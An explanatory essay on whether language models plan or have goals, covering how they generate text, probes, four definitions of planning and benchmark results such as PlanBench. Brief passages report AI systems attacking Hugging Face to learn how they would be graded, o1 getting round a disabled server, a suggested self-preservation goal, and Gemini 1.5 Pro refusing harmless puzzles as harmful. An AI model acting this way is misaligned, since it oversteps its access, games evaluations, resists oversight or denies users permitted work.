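# What counts as planning and having goals in debates about language models

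## What is in dispute, and how do language models produce text?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Many people conclude that because language models only predict the next word, they cannot plan or pursue goals. Others say they can do both. The two sides often use "plan" and "goal" in different senses, and "the model" can refer to at least four different things.

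Researchers first made the claim as a point about training. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) cites 2023 work by Dziri and colleagues and by Yann LeCun for the view that next-token training is not conducive to planning. The usual technical reasons are that a model uses the same amount of computation for every token and that small errors accumulate over a long text.

From 2023 on, commentators also used the claim to answer warnings about AI risk, because those warnings depend on AI systems having goals. In the standard argument, a capable system that pursues almost any objective has a use for resources, and so comes into conflict with anyone else who needs them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Everything could be a red cube, but the two are at odds if either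 project might fail for lack of energy. Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, argues that a dangerous entity would have to devise a plan with subgoals and know when it had achieved each one, which a statistical predictor cannot do. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *The Case Against Superintelligence*, makes a similar argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, reports a practitioner's view that "wanting" made sense for older systems that learned by trial and error from rewards, and that people in the industry based their fears on those systems.

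Some writers who worry about AI accept that language models lack goals but do not find this reassuring. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* accepts that the leading models of its day did not try to maximise anything, but replies that the traditional arguments for AI risk concern goal-directed systems, which somebody will eventually build. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* likewise holds that a future general intelligence need not share the limits of language models. Others dispute that language models lack goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, suggests that a self-preservation goal which nobody gave the systems may explain some of their behaviour.

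The meaning of "goal" also matters to the risk argument. AI Impacts points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without being a coherent agent, and so without seeking everything that might help bring it about. A model could therefore have a goal in this sense without having the kind of goal the risk argument requires.

The dispute was still going on in September 2026. That July, OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a former Anthropic researcher described the attack as part of a "general strategy" to understand how the models would be graded. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to what he sees as an industry-wide habit of reading intentions into what models do.

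### From tokens to agents

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In an example from Millière and Buckner's survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". Such a model is autoregressive, meaning that it produces text one token at a time, with each token conditioned on all earlier ones. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the probability of a complete text, so a network that predicts single tokens also defines a distribution over whole sentences and programs.

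A forward pass is one run of the network, through a fixed number of layers, from input to next-token probabilities. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. At every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector with information from the vectors of earlier tokens, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the vector for "it" to take up information from "class". The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, vary with the input, while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

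To write more than one token, a simple program runs the network in a sampling loop. It picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw that follows the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each pass can use both the text so far and the activations at earlier positions, which are available through attention. Information computed at the start of a line of verse therefore remains available at its end. Whether models use these earlier activations to prepare words well in advance is an empirical question.

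Many recent models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes input for the next, which lets a model solve serial problems that no single forward pass could. But a written plan is uncertain evidence of how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner report findings that the logical validity of the working can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that models sometimes perform better after training on invalid or nonsensical working.

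Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they give the network sequences from a corpus that often contains trillions of words, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The network always receives the true preceding tokens in pretraining, a procedure called teacher forcing, whereas in the sampling loop it receives its own earlier output. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) complain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that people often conflate teacher forcing with sampling, although an objection to one need not apply to the other.

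Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on example conversations and, in most current systems, by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a complete response, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score may reflect a human preference or a check such as whether code runs correctly. It applies to the whole response, and there is no "true" next token for the model to match.

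People disagree about how much this training history reveals about what the trained model does. Millière and Buckner use "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model that learned by predicting tokens only predicts tokens. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares the inference to calling humans mere survival-and-reproduction machines because evolution selected for survival and reproduction. *Against LLM Reductionism* argues that the training objective profoundly shapes the output, but that nobody knows whether the trained network works by optimising for prediction. Newport accepts that networks learn complicated logic and rules from guessing text, but maintains that they still only guess how a real text continues.

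Developers use "agent" to mean a language model together with a control program that can act on the model's output. As Newport describes the cycle, the control program, which is ordinary code written by people, sends the model a description of the situation and the objective, along with a request for the next step. The model generates an answer token by token. The control program carries it out using tools such as a command line or a web browser, then sends back the result with another request. Many agents also have a memory, often a set of files that the control program stores and later adds to the model's input.

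### Four things called "the model"

The phrase "the model" can mean four different things. It can mean the weights, a stored file that does nothing until somebody runs it. It can also mean one forward pass, which takes a text and produces probabilities for the next token. When people say that "the model" solved a puzzle, they usually mean a whole generated text, produced by hundreds or thousands of passes in which earlier tokens affect later ones. In news about models that break into servers, the phrase generally means an entire agent, including its tools and memory.

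The network that produces each token, the whole generated text, and a larger system that includes the model can have different properties. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, Newport argued that language models can never truly plan, whatever their size, because their architectures are "static and feedforward" and cannot iterate. A reader commented that this is true of generating a single token, but that each token goes back into the input, which creates a loop, and that ChatGPT can write out a plan and then follow it. Newport was describing the network that produces each token, while the reader was describing the generation of a whole text. In the same post, Newport allowed that a system combining a language model with a separate planning program might simulate the future.

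### Probes and causal interventions

Researchers who study what happens inside a forward pass rely largely on two methods. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. To test whether a network registers that the subject of a sentence is plural, researchers collect sentences with known singular or plural subjects, record the activations at one layer, train the probe on some of the sentences and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the held-out sentences indicates that the activations carry the information, but the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies it. Millière and Buckner cite a test by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes that were supposed to detect whether a statement is true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

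A probe can accurately read information from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. To test whether it does, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change the activations and observe the output. When Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations, and when researchers changed a square in that internal record, the network's next move changed to suit the altered board. Millière and Buckner treat the two methods together as tests of representation. They add that a state must be able to misrepresent something in order to represent it, and that neither method can establish this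 without a theory of what the state is for.

### One repair, three descriptions

Suppose a user gives an agent a program that fails one of its tests and asks the agent to make all the tests pass. The agent runs the tests, opens the file named in the error message, and edits it. At step 12 its edit fixes the failing test but breaks another, so it undoes the edit. At step 20 it writes a short script to isolate the fault. At step 50 every test passes and it stops. If the agent generates 200 tokens at each step, the run consists of 10,000 forward passes.

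One can describe the run purely by behaviour. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* treats all accounts of AI agents this way, setting aside talk of strategy, goals and wants, and considers only what the programs did. A fuller behavioural description would also cover what the agent does when conditions change, for instance when the fault lies in another file or a tool is missing. If it still ends with a working program across many such variations, many people will say that it has the goal of passing the tests. They will probably also say that it plans, since writing the script at step 20 is useful only for later steps. But the same record is compatible with a retrieved plan, meaning one reproduced from training data with little change. Such a plan fails when the problem departs from familiar cases. Newport gives this kind of explanation for a security test in which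 OpenAI's o1 model found a way round a server that was switched off. He notes that documents on the internet describe the workaround, and says the model was probably continuing text similar to what it had seen in training.

Someone who judges the agent by its internal states looks at the network's activations. To decide whether the agent had a plan, they would ask whether a probe at step 5 can recover which file the agent will edit at step 20, and whether altering that information changes the later edit. To decide whether it had a goal, they would ask whether some state represents "all tests pass" and affects the choice of each action. That state would not have to persist through the run, because the user's instruction stays in the input and the network could form the state again on every pass. If researchers found both, this person would say the agent had a plan and a goal. If each action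 depended only on the latest error message, they would say it had neither, even though the program works and the behaviour is exactly the same. The findings could also be mixed. If the activations held information about the next two or three actions but none about the finished repair, the run would seem to contain a short plan and no goal.

The agent can also be described by how it is built. It consists of a network with a fixed number of layers, a sampling loop, and a control program that executes commands. No part is designed to generate and score alternative repairs, and the only explicit statement of the objective is the one the user typed. A natural conclusion is that the agent does not plan and that the goal belongs to the user. But the agent may also have been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded working code, and its loop lets it try a repair, receive the result and try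 another. A reader who gives weight to these facts could conclude from the same description that the agent both plans and has a goal.

### Three distinctions

Three distinctions underlie these answers. One concerns how a system arrives at its actions. Explicit search means generating several candidate actions or plans at run time, scoring them, and choosing by the scores, as a chess program does when it compares lines of play. Amortised planning means using a learned mapping, or policy, to produce good actions directly, because the computation needed to find them was done during training. The difference is hard to see from outside, as Othello-GPT shows. Its internal representation of the board guides its next move, but Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it plays out several future sequences to look for the best, and they allow that it may be using a sophisticated learned policy. Definitions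 differ on whether such a policy counts as planning.

A different distinction applies to goals. In the representational sense, a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and helps select actions towards it. In the dispositional sense, a goal is a stable tendency to bring about an outcome across varied circumstances, whatever the mechanism. If the repair agent reliably produced working code by reacting to one error message after another, it could have a goal in the dispositional sense but not the representational one.

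The third distinction is about which facts count as evidence. An architectural criterion is based on how a system is built or trained, so someone who uses one can judge the repair agent before it takes its first step. A functional criterion is based on what the system does or what role its states play, regardless of what it is built from. Two people who use functional criteria can still disagree about the agent if one looks for an internal state and the other for a pattern of behaviour.

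## What do different fields mean by planning?

Researchers in at least four fields define "planning" differently, and a system that plans by one field's definition may not plan by another's. In classical AI planning, which grew out of work on robots, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. In reinforcement learning, it means using a model of the environment to compute a better policy. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, look for an internal representation of later output that influences the output before it. People who build language-model agents usually mean that the model writes a list of steps and then follows it. A puzzle with three toy blocks can show how these definitions differ.

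### Three blocks on a table

The blocks world is a standard teaching example in AI. In the version from the lecture notes *Planning 1*, a robot hand can hold one block at a time, only one block can sit directly on another, and any number can stand on the table. Blocks A, B and C start side by side on the table. The goal is a tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom.

Count lifting a block and setting it down as one move. The hand can lift any block that has nothing on top of it, and can set it down on the table or on another uncovered block. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements: one with all of them on the table, six with one block on another and the third beside them, and six towers. Six moves are legal at the start, because any block can go onto either of the others, and whichever the hand makes, three are legal next. That gives 18 sequences of two moves, of which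 exactly one builds the tower:

1. Move B onto C.
2. Move A onto B.

No single move builds the tower, so the shortest solution is to move B onto C and then A onto B. The tower requires A to be on B and B to be on C, so either move satisfies one condition if made first. But moving A onto B first covers B, so the hand has to put A back on the table and start again, which makes four moves in all. A system that counted only how many conditions each first move satisfied would rate the two equally.

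### Finding a sequence of actions

The classical definition goes back to STRIPS, a program from around 1970 that planned for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) describe the classical planning problem as finding a sequence of actions that turns an initial state of the world into one of a set of goal states. They assume that only the agent's actions change the world.

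Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, writes the problem as P = (Σ, s₀, S_g), where s₀ is the initial state and S_g is the set of goal states. Σ is the planning domain, which consists of the possible states S, the actions A and a function γ. The function gives the state γ(s, a) that results from taking action a in state s, and has no value where the action is impossible. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. It solves the problem if each action is possible when its turn comes and the last one ends in a goal state:

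γ(… γ(γ(s₀, a₁), a₂) …, aₙ) ∈ S_g

For the blocks, S contains the 13 arrangements and S_g contains only the finished tower. A contains nine moves, since each of the three blocks can go on the table or on either of the other two.

To find the solution, a program needs a description of when each move is possible and what it changes. STRIPS stored this as a list of preconditions, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. Moving B from the table onto C requires both blocks to be uncovered. It deletes "B is on the table" and "C is uncovered", and adds "B is on C". STRIPS treated everything else as unchanged. When it could not prove that the goal already held, it looked for actions that would add the facts missing from the proof. Fikes and Nilsson call this only a heuristic because it ignored the deletions, which could mislead the search. For example, moving A onto B adds a fact the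 goal needs, but deletes "B is uncovered", which is needed to achieve the other half of the goal.

"Planning" can refer to a process or to the plan it produces. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso informally describe planning as choosing and organising actions for some purpose, and add that it requires an ability to predict the actions' effects. The formal definition of a solution concerns only the sequence of actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses the formal definition to test systems built on language models. Each task is described in ordinary language, and a checker compares every action with a formal model that the system never sees. A system that guesses the right actions passes this check even if it didn't predict their effects.

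### Improving a policy

In reinforcement learning, planning is any computation that takes a model of the environment and produces or improves a policy. Here a "model" is anything that predicts the next state and reward; it need not involve language. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, so planning need not produce a sequence of actions.

A program could plan for the blocks in this sense by computing D(s), the number of moves that separate each arrangement s from the finished tower. It sets D to 0 for the tower and repeatedly applies

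D(s) = 1 + minₐ D(γ(s, a))

which adds one move to the distance of the best arrangement within reach. After one round, the arrangement with B on C and A beside them has the value 1. The second round gives 2 to the start, and also to the arrangement with B on A and C beside them. By the fourth round every arrangement has a value, and none is above 4. The policy is then to make whichever move leads to the lowest value. At the start it chooses B onto C, but it also has an answer for the 11 other unfinished arrangements. The two-move solution works from only one of those 11, the arrangement with B on A and C beside them.

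In reinforcement learning, improving a policy counts as planning, so a program can plan without solving the problem. If it stops after one round of improvement, it has learned to put A on B once B is on C, but not which move to make first. Its policy is better than before, even though it has not found a sequence of moves from the start to the goal.

The opposite case is a robot that learns by trial and error with real blocks and has no model to predict what its moves will do. After enough practice, it may make the two right moves every time. A checker that looks only at the sequence would accept those moves as a valid plan, but in reinforcement learning terms, the robot has learned without planning. It might even update its estimates with the same formula a planning program uses, but it applies the formula to real moves instead of simulated ones.

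### A later output that shapes an earlier one

Interpretability researchers needed a definition of planning that applies to networks with no separate planning component. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a language model engages in latent planning if an internal representation of a later word or concept causes it both to produce that word or concept beyond the next token and to produce a context that fits. In their example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" planned if a representation of "accountant" made it write "an" instead of "a". In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) likewise divide planning into a forward stage, which creates the representation, and a backward stage, which uses it to choose the words in between.

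Suppose a language model reads the block puzzle and writes out the two moves. To plan in this sense, it must represent "A onto B" before it writes the first move, and must choose the first move partly because of that representation. Researchers could test this with a causal intervention that replaces the representation of "A onto B" with one of "C onto B". B onto A would suit the new second move, while B onto C would leave C stuck underneath. If the model switches its first move to B onto A, its representation of the second move influenced its choice of the first. If it still opens with B onto C and then writes the impossible "C onto B", it has planned forward but not backward, because it represented the second move in advance without using it to choose the first.

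A model can solve the puzzle without doing any of this. It may start by moving B onto C because similar puzzles in its training data often start that way, and work out the second move only when it gets there. Its answer is then a valid classical plan produced without latent planning. Finding the finished tower in the model's activations with a probe isn't enough to show latent planning either, because the puzzle itself describes the tower and the probe may be reading a copy of that description. Hanna and Ameisen similarly argue that most earlier work on latent planning looked for evidence of a goal but not for reasoning directed at it.

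A model can also plan internally and get the answer wrong. If it chooses "C onto B" as the last move and first moves B onto A to prepare for it, it meets both conditions but builds the tower upside down. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small model, sometimes planned towards incorrect answers when writing code. On other tasks the model improvised, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it would plan and when it would improvise.

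### A written list of steps

In work on agents, a plan is usually a piece of text. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) starts from the classical definition but treats a question as the initial state, a correct and efficient answer as the goal, and high-level written steps as the actions. The classical terms lose much of their precision when used this way. "Build the tower from the bottom up" is good advice for stacking blocks, but no function γ gives the arrangement that results from it, so a program cannot check it as it would check "move B onto C".

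The agent also has to follow what it wrote. ReAct is an agent design in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. Its designers, quoted by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, say the reasoning helps the model "induce, track, and update action plans". We could test that claim on the blocks by changing the agent's list before it acts, so that it describes a different tower. If the agent builds the new tower, it is using the list, but if it builds the original one, the list may have played no part.

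An agent can pass this test without any latent planning. Once the list is in its input, it can read off each move in turn, just as it would if a person had written the list. Conversely, a network that sends commands straight to the robot hand could represent the second move while choosing the first, and so plan in the interpretability sense without writing anything.

An agent can also build the tower without a complete plan in either form. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues distinguish offline planning, where a system returns the whole sequence before anything happens, from planning-by-acting, where an agent observes, decides and acts in turn. An agent that plans by acting might move B, look at the table, and then decide what to do with A. They prove that planning-by-acting is never harder than offline planning if the agent has enough steps, because it could work out a full plan first and then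 carry it out. In their tests, though, agents did worse with planning-by-acting than with offline planning.

### Dimensions of planning

The four definitions also leave a good deal unspecified. Two systems that both count as planning by the same definition can differ along seven dimensions:

- Time horizon is how far ahead the system looks, which for the blocks means one move or two.
- Specificity is how exact the plan is. "Start at the bottom" is a vague plan, and "B onto C" is an exact one.
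- The range of options is how many possibilities the system considers. It might examine all 18 two-move sequences or only one.
- Dependence between steps is how far one step constrains another. Moving A onto B has to wait until B is on C, whereas three blocks that only had to go into a box could go in any order.
- A plan is implicit if the system merely keeps information that will probably be useful later, and explicit if it recognises a future constraint and changes what it does now to meet it. Leaving A on the table because B must stay uncovered is explicit planning.
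- A plan can be written in the output or internal to the system.
- Consistency is whether the system decides once and keeps to its decision, or reconsiders at every step.

Maar and colleagues use "implicit" and "explicit" for a different contrast. They call a plan implicit when it is in the model's activations and explicit when it is in the output. A model that picks its first move to suit its second, without stating a plan in its output, therefore plans implicitly in their terms but explicitly in the sense above.

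| Dimension | Classical AI | Reinforcement learning | Interpretability | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Fixed: as far as the goal | Open | Beyond the next token, otherwise open | Open |
| Specificity | Fixed: every action named | Fixed for the current action only | Partly fixed: a later word, concept or property | Open |
| Range of options | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Dependence between steps | Fixed: each action must be possible after those before it | Open | Fixed: earlier output depends on a representation of later output | Open |
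| Implicit or explicit | Explicit as a process, open if only the sequence counts | Explicit | Explicit | Open |
| Written or internal | Open | Open | Internal | Written |
| Consistency | Open | Open | Open | Partly fixed: actions follow the list, but the list may change |

Many people would say that planning means weighing alternatives, but a system can meet any of these definitions after considering a single course of action, as long as it is the right kind. Adding a requirement for alternatives leads to the separate dispute over whether a planner must search. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) treats alternatives as something to measure, along with the time horizon, rather than as a requirement. Its experiments indicate that the horizon varies with the task and that models retain information about correct continuations they did not use.

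"Fixed" specificity also depends on how someone has described the world. In one of Nau's examples, a service robot's plan contains a single action for going from a room to the hall. The plan is exact at the level of rooms, but it leaves out the steps the robot has to take to get through the door: identifying the type of door, moving close to the knob, grasping it, turning it and pulling.

Consistency matters most when something goes wrong. The classical definition assumes that actions work as described, but Shakey's often did not, so Fikes and Nilsson gave the robot a separate program to monitor its progress. After each action, the monitor checked whether the goal already held. If not, it checked whether the conditions for carrying out the last step held, then those for the last two steps, and so on back through the plan. The robot resumed at the first point where the conditions held, and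 made a new plan only if it found no such point. If B slipped off C and landed on the table, the hand would try that move again. If somebody else had already finished the tower, the hand would stop. Fikes and Nilsson reused old plans because they assumed that making new ones took a lot of work, not because a planner has to be consistent.

### Speech and journeys

Ordinary usage is at least as broad as the technical definitions. Michela Milano of the University of Bologna, in an endorsement of Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, calls planning an intrinsic human ability that even young children show. People plan a journey deliberately, comparing routes, checking that each connection leaves time for the next, and often writing the result down. They also plan their speech a few words ahead, usually without noticing. Maar and colleagues cite research on this kind of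 speech planning and argue that language models could plan in a similarly simple way even if they are poor at harder planning problems, as people often are.

Planning a journey is close to the classical definition, and planning the end of a sentence is close to the interpretability one. So if one person says a language model cannot plan because it does not compare routes, and another says it can because it prepares a word in advance, both may be using "plan" in an ordinary way.

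## Does success on planning problems show that a model plans?

Classical planning problems make good tests because a program can check whether a sequence of actions reaches the goal. Researchers give a language model the rules, a starting state and a goal, and check its answer with such a program. Then they rename the objects and actions, so that familiar wording no longer helps, and test the model again. The best models now solve about as many of these problems as specialised planning programs, even after renaming. This is strong evidence that the models can produce valid plans, but much weaker evidence about how they produce them.

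### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known test of this kind. Its main set has 600 blocks-world problems with three to five blocks. Each prompt gives the rules in ordinary English and usually includes one solved example. Picking up a block and stacking it count as two actions, so the three-block tower described earlier takes four actions. The problems in the set take between two and 16.

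Any valid plan counts as a success, even a wasteful one. In one example, the validator accepted a plan in which GPT-4 needlessly took a red block off a blue one and used six actions when four were enough.

Words such as "block" and "stack" connect a problem to what a model learned about blocks in training, which may include solved examples. The renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but replaces the names with misleading words, so "stack" might become "overcome". Another version uses random strings of characters. A classical planner treats all three versions as the same problem because it uses only the actions' preconditions and effects. A model that works from the stated rules should also solve the renamed problems, while one that retrieves plans by their wording should fail.

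The early results were consistent with retrieval. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the renamed ones. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

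| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, one solved example | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, one solved example | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no example | 62.6% | 0.8% | Not reported |
| o1-preview, no example | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even o1-preview had clear limits. It solved only 23.63% of 110 larger problems that used ordinary names and needed at least 20 actions. When the researchers changed 100 of the small problems so that no plan could work, it recognised 27 as impossible and gave a complete but useless plan for 54. Fast Downward solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

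### Newer models against classical planners

These results are now out of date. The most informative recent comparison is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with models from 2026. It uses 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including blocks, elevators, planetary rovers and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The blocks problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need more than 1,000 actions. Each model had one attempt at each problem and could not use tools, so it could not write a planning program and run it. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core.

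| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's total is impressive. But its lead comes entirely from two domains with repetitive patterns of action, making sandwiches and collecting spanners. In the other six, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 156. The comparison also accepts any valid plan, and classical planners are still well ahead at finding the shortest one. They also use far less computing power.

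Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems after the renaming, and recognising the original domains does not seem to explain why the drop was so small. In its written reasoning, the model consistently identified four of the eight domains from the structure of the rules alone, for example by recognising Sokoban in a grid where something pushes objects. It never identified the other four. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen much more in those four, but it fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

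This is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro does not depend on familiar names. It is weaker evidence that the model works out each plan from scratch, because a model that cannot name a domain could still apply a method it learned from similar problems.

### Kambhampati's two claims

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a co-author of the PlanBench studies, is the best-known sceptic about planning in language models. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues make two separate claims. The first is that the models' plans are unreliable. GPT-4 averaged about 12% across the domains tested, and its successors also did badly. The second is that the models are probably doing "approximate retrieval of plans" and not actual planning. Kambhampati also argues from the constant time a model takes per token,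 but this argument is about architecture and does not depend on test scores.

The scores test the reliability claim directly because it is about outputs. The low figures are out of date, but part of the claim still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems with ordinary names, and nothing in its method guarantees that a plan is valid. A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a wrong plan that looks correct until someone checks it.

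The scores are only indirect evidence about the retrieval claim. GPT-4 did far worse on renamed problems, as we would expect if it found plans by their wording. Valmeekam and colleagues also report that an older model, InstructGPT-3, got fewer problems right when they replaced the solved example in the prompt with a different one, which they took as a sign of pattern matching.

Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the key for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary terms. Language models translate well, so they expected the key to close much of the gap if GPT-4 could combine translating with solving. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems. This suggests it was bad at combining translating with solving, but doesn't show how it solved the ordinary problems it got right. It might have retrieved those plans, or worked them out by a process that needed familiar words to keep track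 of the blocks.

Retrieval of whole plans is a poor explanation of the newer results. Corrêa and colleagues generated new problems, and a model is unlikely to have stored valid plans for them, some of which run to hundreds of actions. But a model can also retrieve a method. In the blocks problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This well-known strategy works for any number of blocks and doesn't require comparing alternative plans. If "retrieval" includes recalling a general method and applying it correctly to a new case, it covers much of what people do when they plan, and the claim that models only retrieve is weak evidence that they don't plan.

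Kambhampati's group had called earlier models approximate retrievers, but when the scores changed, it said that o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner". It based this partly on the scores and partly on a guess that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 which reasoning steps to take. The group acknowledged that this guess was speculation, because OpenAI kept the details and the full reasoning private.

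### Pairing a model with a checker

Kambhampati and colleagues think language models can help with planning because the models are good at supplying knowledge of what actions are available. But they think models are bad at resolving conflicts between actions, which is necessary for assembling them into a plan that works. For example, a model asked to plan a wedding can list sensible things to do, and a reader may not notice that two of them conflict.

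Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, puts the model in a loop with external critics. The model proposes a plan, the critics check it against a formal description of the domain or against other requirements, and the control program sends any errors back to the model with a request for another attempt. The system returns only plans that pass the checks, so any plan it returns is guaranteed to be correct, but the model may never propose one that works. An earlier test of the approach, which Valmeekam and colleagues cite, reached 82% on a subset of the ordinary blocks problems and 70% in Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane.

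Having the model check its own work was not an adequate substitute in their experiments. GPT-4 did worse on graph-colouring problems, in which neighbouring points must have different colours, when it criticised its own solutions than when it just gave its first answer. It sometimes rejected correct solutions and went on to give wrong ones.

The case for an external verifier doesn't depend on the retrieval claim, because anyone who acts on a plan has reason to check it, whether the model retrieved it or reasoned it out. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that pairing o1 models with external verifiers improved their results and guaranteed correctness.

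Other designs use the model differently. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) has the model translate a problem into a formal planning language and leaves the search to a classical planner. This beat direct planning by language models in all three domains tested, although direct planning was competitive in one. *GenePlan* (2026) uses GPT-4o to evolve generalised plans, which are meant to solve any problem in a domain. On a measure of plan quality where 1 is best, these plans averaged 0.91, against 0.93 for Fast Downward. Removing meaningful names made it much harder for GPT-4o to produce working solutions.

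A high score from an LLM-Modulo system reflects both the model and the tests applied to its plans. The system generates candidate plans and tests them, which is at least close to explicit search, even if the model only guesses.

### Why a model might fail

A model can fail a planning problem for reasons that have little to do with planning. In the clearest case, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld questions on the grounds that answering would be harmful. The researchers left it out of the Mystery scores, but a grader that counted every missing plan as a failure would have given it zero.

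A more common possibility is that the model loses track of where the blocks are. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a starting arrangement and a list of legal actions, and asked only what the blocks would look like afterwards. It got 31.8% right. A model that makes this mistake so often could choose a sensible approach and still write an impossible action halfway through.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tried to separate the abilities that a planning score combines. They gave small open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some asked whether an action was possible or what it would change. Others asked whether a state could be reached at all, or which facts must become true in any successful plan. In the three-block problem, for example, the hand must hold A at some point. The researchers then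 fitted statistical models from educational testing to the answers. The version they preferred uses two abilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts the difference between each ability and its matching difficulty into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to work out what individual actions do, but barely improved the ability to work out what is reachable. The evidence for exactly two abilities is moderate. Adding the second raised the accuracy of predictions on held-out answers from 84.7% to 86.1%.

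Huang and colleagues also trained a probe to read from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements, so the activations held information that did not appear in the models' answers. This makes a wrong answer weaker evidence that the relevant information was missing. Given the usual limits of probes, though, it doesn't show that the models had worked out the solution and then failed to report it.

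Many people would presumably also do worse on blocks problems if "stack" became a string of random characters, since they could no longer picture the blocks. An early version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) asked 50 people to solve one ordinary blocks problem each, and 39 succeeded, but it did not give them the renamed problems. If some people failed the renamed problems, we would conclude that they plan better with familiar material, not that they had been retrieving plans all along. The same explanation is available for a model whose score falls.

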